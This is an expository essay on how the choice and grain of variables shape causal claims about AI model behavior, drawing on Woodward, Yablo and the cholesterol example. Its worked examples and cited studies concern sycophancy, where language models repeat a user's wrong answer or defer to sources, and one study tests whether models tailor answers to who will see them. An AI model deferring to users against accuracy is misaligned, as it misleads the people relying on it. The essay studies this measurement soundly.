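# Choosing variables and level of detail in causal explanations of AI model behavior

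## How a causal claim about a model depends on its variables

A causal explanation of an AI model's behavior identifies which features of the model's input or internal state make a difference to what it does. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and produce more text in reply. Researchers usually change something in the prompt, run the model again and check whether the reply changes. If a model accepts a false claim from a user who sounds confident but rejects it from a user who sounds doubtful, the researcher concludes that the user's confidence made the difference.

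That conclusion depends on someone's choice, before the experiment, to describe the prompts as differing in "confidence" rather than in length or tone, and to sort the replies into "accepts" and "rejects". Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system when researchers use different variables, and he assumes that some choices are better than others. He is also the philosopher chiefly responsible for interventionism, the account of causation that most of this debate draws on.

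### Variables and interventions

A variable is a feature that can take two or more exclusive values. "The user states the claim as their own belief" is a variable with the values yes and no, and the temperature of a gas is a variable with a great many values. Objects, such as ion channels and cell membranes, are not variables. Woodward says in *Downward Causation and Levels* that they cannot literally stand in a causal relation, though the voltage across a membrane can. In his view, people have to name the variables to specify a causal claim clearly. "The prompt caused the reply" is therefore unclear because it doesn't identify which feature of the prompt mattered or what alternative that feature is being compared with.

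An intervention is a change to one variable made so that any change in the outcome comes only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a change as "surgical" and gives four conditions, due to Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for an intervention I on a variable X with respect to an outcome Y:

- I alone fixes the value of X and overrides whatever normally determines it.
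- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I is not itself the effect of something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

A drug trial violates the condition on bypassing routes if patients recover because being handed a pill cheers them up, since the drug itself does not cause the recovery.

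Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x, to distinguish setting a value from observing it. For example, low atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. A low reading is therefore evidence of a storm, so P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand gives no information about the weather, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

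With these pieces the interventionist condition for causation is short. X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability distribution of Y. The size of the effect depends on the background circumstances B, meaning the values of Y's other causes, so the encyclopedia defines it relative to them:

E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

Here E is the expected value of Y, and x and x′ are the two values being compared. Because "intervention" is itself a causal term, the definition does not reduce causation to something non-causal. It is still usable, because a researcher can check whether I meets the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y.

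An explanation must do slightly more. Blanchard's *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020) restates Woodward's conditions for a minimally adequate explanation of why Y took the value y. The explanation must truly report that some variable X, distinct from Y, had the value x. It must also correctly describe how Y would respond to interventions on X, and there must be at least one other value of X, a contrast value, under which Y would have come out differently. Woodward says such an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

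### A language model as a function

A language model with fixed weights (the numbers it acquired in training) is a function that maps each exact prompt, specified character by character, to a probability distribution over replies. For an exact prompt x, that distribution is P(reply | do(prompt = x)). An exact prompt is a microstate, meaning one fully specified case at the finest grain under consideration. Grain is how finely a description divides cases.

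AI models suit interventions better than most objects of causal inquiry. A researcher with a copy of a model can run one prompt a thousand times from the same starting state and count the replies, whereas a psychologist can ask a person a question for the first time only once. Because the researcher also writes the prompt, the prompt and the reply have no hidden common cause, unlike a barometer reading and a storm, which both depend on air pressure. Interventions are harder to control on models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company may place its own instructions ahead of the user's text or replace the model without notice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists secrecy and reproducibility among the open concerns about research on such systems.

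Millière and Buckner also remark that a whole language model could in principle be written as a single composite function, but that this description alone would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a given context. The function could be used to work out the model's reply in any hypothetical case, but only for one exact prompt at a time. People instead ask whether flattery, credentials or a confident tone matters. A vast number of prompts share each of these features, and to set one, a researcher has to write a particular prompt that has it. If the choice among those prompts changes the result, the intervention is ambiguous.

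### Eight prompts and three experimenters

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a causal claim depends on its variables. A user tells a language model a wrong sum, such as 17 + 26 = 45, and the outcome is whether the model repeats it in its reply. The prompts vary in whether the user states the sum as their own belief or reports it as someone else's, whether the user claims to be a professor, and whether the user says "please". Combining these features gives eight prompts.

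| Prompt | Whose belief is the sum? | User claims to be a professor | User says "please" | Rate at which the model repeats the wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's own | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| 2 | The user's own | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| 3 | The user's own | No | Yes | 0.8 |
| 4 | The user's own | No | No | 0.8 |
| 5 | Someone else's | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| 6 | Someone else's | Yes | No | 0.1 |
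| 7 | Someone else's | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| 8 | Someone else's | No | No | 0.1 |

Suppose that three experimenters study this model and that none of them has seen the table.

The experimenter who cares about credentials writes prompts in which a polite user states the wrong sum as their own belief, and she varies only whether the user claims to be a professor. She compares prompts 1 and 3 and finds that the model agrees with the user at a rate of 0.8 in both. She concludes that the model usually goes along with wrong sums and that the user's status has no effect.

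A colleague studying politeness uses prompts in which an ordinary user passes on a wrong sum that a neighbor believes, with or without "please" (prompts 7 and 8). He finds that the model repeats the sum at a rate of 0.1 in both cases, and reports that it seldom repeats wrong sums and that politeness has no effect.

The last experimenter varies whose belief it is, leaving out the professor and "please", so she compares prompt 4 with prompt 8. She finds 0.8 against 0.1 and reports that the model's reliability depends heavily on whether the user has endorsed the mistake.

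Each intervention was clean, and each finding is true of the model in the circumstances tested. But someone who read only the study of credentials would call the model sycophantic, and someone who read only the study of manners would call it dependable. More runs would not reconcile these conclusions. Going from 100 to 10,000 runs per prompt cuts the standard error on a rate of 0.8 from 0.04 to 0.004, but each experimenter only gets a more precise answer to the question they happened to ask.

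Their experiments do protect them from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Suppose a fourth researcher works from logs of real conversations, in which 90 percent of self-described professors state the sum as their own belief and only 30 percent of other users do. The model then repeats the wrong sum to professors at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and to everyone else at a rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The gap of 0.42 is real in the logs, but it disappears under intervention. Like the barometer needle, the professor feature is correlated with the outcome without causing it, so setting it changes nothing in any row of the table.

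The same test applies to explanations. Suppose the model repeats the wrong sum in reply to prompt 1. "Because the user claimed to be a professor" fails Woodward's conditions, as the birth control pills explanation does, because the rate is still 0.8 without the claim. "Because the user stated the sum as their own belief" meets them, since the rate falls to 0.1 under the contrast value. Blanchard states the conditions for outcomes that follow with certainty, so here they have to be applied to the rate instead of the outcome itself.

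### Two experiments on real models

The example simplifies a pattern measured in *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, each prefaced with a user's endorsement of a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average. Not all of this is deference, since a model guessing among the four options would choose it a quarter of the time. Changing the user's claimed expertise from beginner to advanced moved the rate by at most 4.4 percent in any one model. All seven models agreed more often when the wording was "I believe" rather than "they believe", by 13.6 percent on average. As in the table, whose belief it was mattered more than the user's claimed expertise,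 though the real contrast is much weaker than the table's 0.8 against 0.1.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, varied the source of a claim separately from its content and found evidence that such models do not simply defer to the user and ignore authority. They tested four commercial models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 line and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 line, on questions the models had answered correctly on their own. They then added a claim in favor of a particular wrong option and changed only its source. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. But they followed an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of past accuracy was higher. When the user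 and a credible source backed different wrong options in one prompt, the models that changed their answer tended to side with the source.

An experimenter who compares the user with a neutral third party will report that the user's endorsement sways the model, but one who compares the user with an expert will find the user's influence rather weak. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to the user is partly a case of a more general tendency to revise answers in light of whatever the prompt contains. They also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the models were tailoring their answers to whoever would see them, at least for factual questions with fixed options.

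The two teams still seem to disagree about authority. They used different models and different questions, and they varied different kinds of authority: Wang and colleagues changed the credentials that the user claimed, while Shapira and colleagues changed the credentials of someone the user cited. Without an experiment that varies the two separately in the same model, we can't tell whether the teams disagree because their models behave differently or because they use "authority" to mean different things. The phrasing of the user's message may also matter. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites findings by other researchers that models defer substantially more when the message is not phrased as a question. Nobody in the eight-prompt example varied this feature.

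### Which variables, and at what grain

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism, as Woodward first presented it, does not effectively constrain which variables enter a causal explanation. The eight prompts in the example can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and each division is a two-valued variable that an experimenter could in principle test. Only three of these variables have a name in the example. If every prompt counts equally, the average rate differs between the two groups in 93 of the 127 divisions, so finding a difference does not indicate that the variable is a good one. Only one division separates all the 0.8 prompts from all the 0.1 prompts.

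The other question is how finely to describe them, and it remains even for someone who has noticed that the user's own belief matters. The narrower variable "a professor states the sum as their own belief" is true of prompts 1 and 2 and false of the other six. The rate is 0.8 where it is true and averages 0.33 where it is false. That difference is real, but it wrongly suggests that the professor is part of the cause. The finest variable available, the exact prompt, has eight values and gives the right rate in every case, but "own belief" does so with only two. Under the philosopher Stephen Yablo's criterion of proportionality, a cause should be described in enough detail to account for the effect and no more, which favors "own belief". Philosophers still dispute whether drawing more distinctions makes a description a worse explanation when it predicts just as well.

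## What makes a variable fit for an experiment

We could tell that the right variable for the eight prompts was whose belief the sum is only by consulting the table of rates. An experimenter has to choose variables before seeing any rates. Woodward defends several criteria for choosing them, all meant to help find causal explanations. He denies that relying on this aim makes the choice arbitrary, because once a researcher has adopted it, the nature of the system determines which variables serve it well.

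### Woodward's criteria

Some criteria apply to a variable by itself, and others to its relation to the other variables in a study.

- The values of a variable should exclude one another. "Tone", with the values polite and confident, fails because a message can be both, so politeness and confidence need a variable each.
- It should be clear what would count as intervening on the variable. Anyone can add the word "please" to a prompt, but "make the user more sophisticated" leaves open what to write.
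- Different ways of setting the variable to the same value should have the same effect on the outcome. "The user puts pressure on the model" fails if flattery and threats, which are both pressure, move the model in opposite directions.
- A researcher should be able to set each variable without disturbing the others. "The user asserts a sum" and "the prompt contains a sum" fail together, because no prompt has the first feature and lacks the second.
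- Other things being equal, people should be able to manipulate and measure the variable in practice. A researcher can write a prompt in which the user claims to be a professor, but no prompt can make the user a professor.
- The variables should be able to express the dependencies that exist. If a researcher codes every reply as accepting or rejecting the sum, a change from flat acceptance to hedged acceptance leaves no trace in the data.
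- The causal relation should be stable, meaning that it holds when background conditions change. An effect of flattery that appears in arithmetic, law and medicine is worth more than one that appears with a single question.
- The cause should be proportional to the effect, as "the user states the sum as their own belief" is and "a professor states the sum as their own belief" is not.
- The variables should permit a sparse description, with few causal relations in it.

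Sparseness depends heavily on which variables are used together. For the same eight prompts, we could replace "own belief" with a variable called "match", which is yes when a professor states their own belief or a non-professor reports someone else's, and no otherwise. Match is yes for prompts 1, 2, 7 and 8. Together with "professor" and "please", it identifies each prompt as well as "own belief" did. But the average rate is 0.45 whether match is yes or no, and also whether or not the user is a professor. An experimenter who randomized all of these variables and looked at each one's average effect would report that none of them matters, even though match and professor together determine the rate, just as "own belief" does by itself.

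McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, adds that a variable's values should be exhaustive, so that every case under consideration has one of them. "The user's own belief or someone else's" is exhaustive for the eight prompts, but it doesn't cover a prompt that simply asks for the sum of 17 and 26, because that prompt attributes no wrong answer to anybody. Whether a variable is exhaustive therefore depends on which cases the researcher is considering.

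Some doubt that such criteria settle the choice of variables in practice. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* defends variable choices by appeal to the available measurements, data and modeling techniques, a constraint it calls the "tyranny of availability". Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that Woodward's criteria are difficult to apply to the concepts social scientists use, many of which are contested. Research on language models often borrows social science terms such as "authority", "pressure" and "flattery", so it probably faces the same difficulty.

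### Causes relative to a set of variables

In Woodward's 2003 account, X is a direct cause of Y with respect to a set of variables V if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probabilities, while other interventions hold every other variable in V fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while all variables in V that are not on that chain stay fixed.

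Whether a variable is a direct cause depends on the variable set V. Suppose a user's stated belief in a wrong sum leads a model to open its written reasoning with a sentence of agreement, and that sentence leads it to repeat the wrong sum. A researcher who records only the prompt and the final answer will correctly call the user's belief a direct cause of the answer. If she adds the opening sentence to V and holds it fixed by writing it herself, the user's belief may no longer make any difference. If so, the belief is a contributing cause but not a direct one. Both descriptions are correct because each is relative to a different set of variables.

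The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that Woodward's definitions make causation relative to someone's choice of variables. Woodward replied in 2008 that direct causation is relative in this way but contributing causation is not. On his clarified definition, X is a contributing cause of Y if it meets the definition's conditions in some set of variables, even one nobody has thought of.

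The clarification matters when two effects cancel. In an invented example, a model repeats a wrong sum at a rate of 0.3. A user's claim to be a professor raises the rate by 0.2, but it also prompts the model to check the arithmetic step by step, which lowers the rate by 0.2, so the rate stays at 0.3. If the researcher switches the checking off, the claim raises the rate to 0.5. With only the claim and the answer as variables, no intervention on the claim changes the rate. Under Woodward's clarified definition, the claim is still a cause of the answer, because it is a cause relative to a larger set of variables that includes checking.

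There is a good argument against that verdict and for keeping contributing causation relative to a variable set too. It starts from Woodward's principle that there is "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". Someone who doesn't know about the checking step could correctly believe that the professor claim affects the answer and still have no idea how to use the claim to change the answer. They would have causal knowledge without knowing how to control things, and interventionism set out to explain the connection between the two. Even so, once the variable set is chosen, what happens under each intervention is an objective matter.

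Defining a direct cause as one with no possible intermediate variable doesn't help. Nearly every causal claim in biology and the social sciences leaves out intermediate steps, and a language model computes its reply through many successive layers, so hardly any feature of a prompt would count as a direct cause of anything. Interventionists also can't dismiss exact cancellation as a rare coincidence. Exercise warms the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it, and under ordinary conditions the two effects largely offset each other because evolution selected for a steady temperature. Training that penalizes a model when credentials influence its answers could conceivably make effects cancel in a similar way.

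Both sides predict the same result for every experiment on the professor claim, so the dispute is about when to use the word "cause". The relative usage seems safer to me in reports of experiments only if the report names the set of variables. For example, "the claim had no effect on the answer" is true of the experiment with two variables, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model ignores credentials.

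### Total cholesterol

Even with the set of variables fixed, the effect of an intervention may depend on how it is carried out. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets lower the total by changing LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results.

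The table gives their probabilities of heart disease for two versions of the case. In both, the levels of HDL and LDL determine total cholesterol by definition.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, version A | Heart disease, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

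In version A, a doctor told to set total cholesterol to medium could produce high HDL and low LDL, which gives a probability of 0.1, or low HDL and high LDL, which gives 0.8. This intervention on a coarse variable is ambiguous because the doctor can carry it out in several finer ways.

Observing the population does not remove the ambiguity. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL. The probability of heart disease is then 0.48 in the whole population and 0.61 among people with medium total cholesterol, because nearly three quarters of that group have high LDL rather than high HDL. A drug that brought people to a medium level by raising their HDL would cut the probability to 0.1, even though these figures would lead a doctor to expect a medium level to be worse than average.

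A researcher asked for the effect of setting the total to medium could honestly give the whole range of possible effects, average over them using prior probabilities, or admit that the information does not settle the question. Giving one number from the range would be misleading, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomized trial produces just such a number. Randomization ensures that the treated and untreated groups are alike at the start, but it does not reveal that the result depends on which drug the trial used to change the total.

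Version B has the same two ways of reaching a medium level of total cholesterol, but both give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is then determinate, meaning that it is the same however someone carries out the ambiguous intervention. The same variable can have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. Spirtes and Scheines also include a disease that depends only on HDL, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Even in version B, setting total cholesterol to medium can give either probability of that disease.

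Ignoring the possibility that an intervention is ambiguous can also lead to false conclusions from purely observational data. When Spirtes and Scheines assume in version A that all interventions are unambiguous, the standard methods yield the conclusion that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the HDL disease. This is false because changing the total by changing HDL also changes the disease. Without the assumption, the methods return "can't tell". Casini et al. (2021) show that ill-defined variables can cause errors in standard methods of causal search, and they propose detecting such variables by breaking the data down into statistically independent components.

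### Must interventions be well defined?

The cholesterol case suggests that X should be treated as a cause of Y only if interventions on X are well defined. Researchers disagree about what this rule requires. The statistician Paul Holland held that only treatments can be causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign to a subject, such as a drug or a diet. That excludes attributes such as obesity, because nobody can change an attribute without changing other characteristics of the person.

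Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, finds Holland's test too restrictive, since scientists often successfully study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition. The test is also too permissive for prompts. A researcher sets every character of a prompt, so every feature of the text counts as a treatment, including features whose effects, like those of total cholesterol, depend on how they are changed.

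Consistency is a looser and more influential requirement. It says that every way of setting X to x must lead to the same outcome, or the same distribution of outcomes. Its defenders include the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman. VanderWeele (2018) states a version in the appendix to *On Well-Defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*. In this version, a hypothetical intervention is just the specification that X = x, possibly contrary to fact. It is well defined for a given outcome and population if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, under that specification. On this view, researchers don't have to describe the physical procedure for setting X if the choice of procedure makes no difference.

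Dong accepts that inconsistent results are a warning but argues that they have two different sources. In the cholesterol case, the effect is ill defined. Even a perfect intervention on total cholesterol would leave open what happens to HDL and LDL, so the remedy is to replace the total with its components. In other cases the effect is well defined, and the studies disagree because at least one of them used an imperfect intervention that also affected the outcome by another route. The researcher can then keep the variable and correct for the other route. Pearl defines effects by the ideal operation do(X = x) and also blames inconsistent findings on imperfect real interventions. Dong thinks Pearl underestimates how often the variable is the problem, especially with contested variables such as race, where people disagree about what an intervention would have to change.

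Dong allows that researchers may sometimes choose coarser variables despite some ambiguity, because these are easier to measure, make causal models simpler and reveal patterns that cover more cases. He also recommends asking whether a researcher should use X as a cause in a particular kind of study, instead of asking "Is X a cause?" That question suits experiments on language models, where the same coarse feature might be harmless for one outcome and useless for another.

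### "Social pressure" as a variable

Suppose an experimenter who has not seen the table of eight prompts decides to study social pressure. She counts a prompt as applying pressure if the user states the sum as their own belief, claims to be a professor, or both. Under this definition, six of the prompts apply pressure and numbers 7 and 8 do not. The definition is precise and easy to apply.

The two prompts without pressure have a rate of 0.1. Of the six with pressure, prompts 1 to 4 have a rate of 0.8, and prompts 5 and 6, in which a professor reports someone else's belief, have a rate of 0.1. If all six are equally likely, the average is (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.567, and the measured effect of pressure is 0.567 − 0.1 = 0.467. But she could have produced pressure in other ways:

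| How the experimenter produces pressure | Rate with pressure | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the user's own belief | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All six prompts equally often | 0.567 | 0.467 |
| Half own belief without the professor, half professor without own belief | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Always with a professor reporting someone else's belief | 0.1 | 0 |

The effect can take any value from 0 to 0.7, depending on the mixture. Each row describes a clean experiment on the same model with the same definition of pressure.

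Running the same prompts more times would hide the problem. If she runs each of the six prompts 100 times, the standard error on 0.567 is about 0.015, so the result looks precise even though no prompt in the study has a rate anywhere near 0.567. That error measures how much the figure would vary if she ran the same six prompts again. If she instead treats the six as a sample of the many ways to apply pressure and computes the standard error from the spread between prompts, she gets about 0.15, roughly ten times as large. Reporting the rate for each prompt would be more informative still, because the rates fall into two groups that differ in whose belief the prompt mentions.

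An average can be the right thing to report if it is taken over a meaningful mixture of cases. In the logs of real conversations from the earlier example, suppose that one user in ten claims to be a professor. Pressure then nearly always comes with the user's own belief, and the model repeats the sum in 78 percent of the conversations with pressure. That figure is more useful than 0.567 to a company that wants to know how often its users will get a wrong answer. The company could not use it to predict what happens if a new group of customers brings a different mixture.

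A coarse variable can still have a determinate effect. "Own belief" covers four different prompts, but all four give 0.8. Pressure fails because it groups prompts that affect the model differently. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, explains the cholesterol case the same way, since the inconsistent findings disappear once LDL and HDL replace their sum.

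Shapira and colleagues used prompts that all had a source endorsing a wrong answer, so one could describe them all with a single variable, "someone endorses the wrong answer". But the models followed some kinds of source far more often than others, so the effect measured for this variable would depend on the mixture of sources in the study.

### Side effects of editing a prompt

Experimenters on language models usually set a variable by editing text, and an edit can go wrong in both of the ways Dong distinguishes. The variable may be ambiguous, as pressure is, or it may be clear but the edit may change something else that also affects the reply, which violates the condition on bypassing routes. An edit can change an abstract feature such as "confidence" only by changing words, which also have a length, a tone and a grammatical form.

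Minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in as few words as possible, keep side effects small. Wang and colleagues used one when they compared "I believe" with "they believe", a change of one pronoun that leaves little room for differences in length or politeness. The change still affects more than one thing that a researcher might care about, because in the "I believe" prompt the person who holds the belief is also the person who will read the reply. Testing whether the models respond to ownership of the belief or to the believer's presence in the conversation would take a third kind of prompt, such as one in which the user passes on the belief of someone who has joined the chat.

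A small edit can also have a large side effect. Whether a message is phrased as a question can matter, as *SWAY* notes, so consider a researcher who turns "Is it true, as my neighbor thinks, that 17 + 26 = 45?" into "I think 17 + 26 = 45." The edit changes whose belief it is and also turns a question into a statement. Writing the two missing combinations allows her to separate them. With invented rates:

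| | Someone else's belief | User's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Phrased as a statement | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Her original comparison, from 0.1 to 0.8, suggests that the user's belief adds 0.7. With the phrasing held constant, the belief adds 0.3 in questions and 0.5 in statements. The rest of the 0.7 comes from the phrasing and how the two features combine.

Templates are fixed texts with slots, such as "I am a [beginner / expert] and I believe the answer is [option]". They let a researcher generate thousands of prompts that differ only in the slots, which removes most accidental differences between conditions. But the fixed text is one choice among many, and it stays the same however many questions fill the slots. The study by Wang and colleagues found that claimed expertise had a small effect, which is good evidence about the wording they used but weaker evidence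 about users who show expertise by using technical terms correctly. Repeating an experiment with several templates and reporting how much the results vary would show how much they depend on the wording.

A third method is to have another language model write the counterfactual prompt, for instance by instructing it to rewrite a message so that the user sounds certain. These prompts read more naturally than filled templates and can be based on real users' messages, but the researcher no longer controls what else changes. A model told to add certainty may also correct the spelling, lengthen the message or drop a polite phrase. If it does so in every rewrite, averaging over many prompts does not remove the error.

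As a control, the researcher can have the same model rewrite the message without changing the variable of interest. Suppose the original messages produce a rate of 0.1, rewrites that make the belief the user's own produce 0.6, and rewrites that leave the belief with the neighbor produce 0.25. Comparing the originals with the first set of rewrites gives an effect of 0.5. Comparing the two sets of rewrites gives 0.35, and the remaining 0.15 is the effect of rewriting itself. The correction works only if both instructions cause the same incidental changes. If the model writes longer messages when it expresses conviction than when it paraphrases, the researcher has to measure length and compare messages of similar length.

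## Yablo's criterion of proportionality

Suppose a researcher replaces prompt 8 with prompt 1, and the rate at which the model repeats the wrong sum rises from 0.1 to 0.8. To explain the rise, she has to decide how much of prompt 1 to mention. She could say that a polite professor stated the sum as her own belief, that the user stated it as their own belief, or just that the user mentioned a sum. All three descriptions are true of prompt 1. Yablo's criterion is meant for choosing among such descriptions, though he developed it in 1992 to solve a problem about minds.

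### Pain and the brain

If a person's brain state already guarantees that they wince, their pain seems causally irrelevant to the wince. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, traces this worry to an exclusion principle, which says that X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X causally guarantee it. He illustrates the principle with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who orders his town to wake up. The courthouse clock then booms, but its cogwheels would have made it boom anyway, so the boy's order is causally irrelevant to the boom.

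Yablo answers that a pain is much more closely related to the brain state than the boy's order is to the cogwheels. He compares the relation to that between red and scarlet. Red is a determinable, a general property, and scarlet is one of its determinates, a more specific way of being red. The terms are relative, since red is itself a determinate of colored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* contrasts this relation with the one between a conjunction and its parts. "Red and round" adds roundness to red, and a thing can be round without being red, whereas scarlet does not consist of red plus an independent property.

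For Yablo's purposes the two relations work alike, because in both the specific property includes the general one. If a pigeon has learned to peck at patches that are red and round, a patch's being red and round is sufficient to make it peck, but that does not make the patch's redness irrelevant. Yablo argues that the brain state likewise does not make the pain irrelevant.

Yablo argues that the pain fits the wince better than the exact brain state does, because the person would still have winced if the same pain had come with a slightly different brain state. He is replying to the objection that the brain state is the real cause and the pain is unnecessary.

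### Red, scarlet and colored

Yablo's best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet chip and she pecks. In his 1992 account, several events happen at that place and time: the showing of a scarlet thing, of a red thing and of a colored thing. These are different events because they have different conditions for occurring. If one event's conditions are strictly less demanding than another's, the first event is weaker and the second is stronger. Showing a red thing is weaker than showing a scarlet thing and stronger than showing a colored thing.

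The criterion uses four definitions, in which e is the effect:

- x screens off y from e if and only if e would still have occurred had x occurred without y.
- x is required for e if and only if, for every event weaker than x, e would not have occurred had that weaker event occurred without x.
- x is enough for e if and only if, for every event stronger than x, e would still have occurred had x occurred without that stronger event.
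- x is proportional to e if and only if it is both required for e and enough for e.

The chip's being scarlet is enough for Sophie's peck but not required. If the chip had been red but not scarlet, for example crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. Scarlet is enough because every exact shade of scarlet is red, and Sophie would have pecked at any of them.

Being colored has the opposite fault, because it is required but not enough. A colorless chip would not have interested Sophie, but if the chip had been colored without being red, it might have been blue, and she would have ignored it.

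Red passes both tests, so it is proportional to Sophie's pecking. It is enough because she would have pecked at another shade of red, and it is required because she would not have pecked at another color.

Which color is proportional depends on the bird as well as the chip. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell 2017) describes a second pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. For Alice, scarlet is proportional and red is not enough, because she would not have pecked at a crimson chip.

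Proportionality compares an event only with weaker and stronger versions of itself. Yablo warns against a much stricter test, which he calls superproportionality. Under that test, a cause must screen off every other candidate, and no other candidate may screen it off. In the earlier example, a user states a belief, the model opens its reasoning with a sentence of agreement, and that sentence leads it to repeat the wrong sum. If the sentence would have had the same result without the user's belief, it screens off the belief, so under superproportionality the belief would not be a cause. Almost any cause that works through intermediate steps would fail this test for the same reason.

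He backs the warning with what he calls crude statistics. Suppose any candidate has an even chance of screening off any other. Then a candidate survives comparison with one other with probability 1/4, because it must screen off the other without being screened off itself. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of n candidates survives is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56 percent for two candidates, 82 percent for three and 98 percent for five. Proportionality avoids this problem because the opening sentence is neither a weaker nor a stronger version of the user's belief, so the two do not compete.

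### Three descriptions of prompt 1

The researcher's three descriptions compete, since each is strictly weaker than the one before it. "A polite professor stated it as her own belief" is a conjunction rather than a determinate, but Yablo's test covers both. His definitions depend on whether the effect would still have occurred, but the model's reply is partly a matter of chance, so the test here is whether the rate would still have been 0.8.

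| Description | Prompts it fits | Required? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite professor stated it as her own belief | 1 | No | Yes |
| The user stated it as their own belief | 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The user mentioned a sum | 1 to 8 | Yes | No |

If the user had stated the belief without being a polite professor, the prompt would have been 2, 3 or 4 and the rate would have stayed at 0.8, so the professor and the "please" are unnecessary detail. If the user had mentioned the sum without endorsing it, the prompt would have been one of 5 to 8 and the rate would have dropped to 0.1, so mentioning a sum is not enough. "The user stated it as their own belief" passes both tests. The two remaining entries are trivially "yes" because, among these eight prompts, no description is stronger than the first or weaker than the last.

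The test also rules out less obvious rivals. Any group of the eight prompts that includes prompt 1 can count as a possible description of it, however odd, which gives 128 groups. A group that contains any of prompts 5 to 8 is not enough, because the prompt could have been that one and the rate would have been 0.1. A group that leaves out any of prompts 2 to 4 is not required, because widening it to include the missing prompt would keep the rate at 0.8. This leaves only the group of prompts 1 to 4.

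### Must every cause be proportional?

Under Yablo's principle, c causes e only if no part of c screens c off and c screens off everything it is part of. This implies that the chip's being scarlet did not cause Sophie to peck. McDonald calls this view strong proportionality. Under weak proportionality, being scarlet did cause the peck, but an explanation citing red is better. Woodward, who restated proportionality in terms of interventions, rejects the strong version.

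The problem with the strong version is that it makes many ordinary causal claims false. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a comment on Woodward's work, gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls when someone hangs it on a hook that can hold 20 pounds. It seems true that the picture fell because it weighed 32 pounds. But it would also have fallen at any other weight over 20 pounds. The picture did not have to weigh 32 pounds for it to fall, so under strong proportionality, weighing 32 pounds did not cause the fall.

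Yablo's own examples invite the same objection. He used the criterion to explain why Socrates died because he drank the hemlock and not because he guzzled it, since sipping it would also have killed him. But another lethal poison would have killed him too, so by the same reasoning the cause of his death was drinking a lethal poison, not drinking hemlock. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since Socrates could have died without drinking anything.

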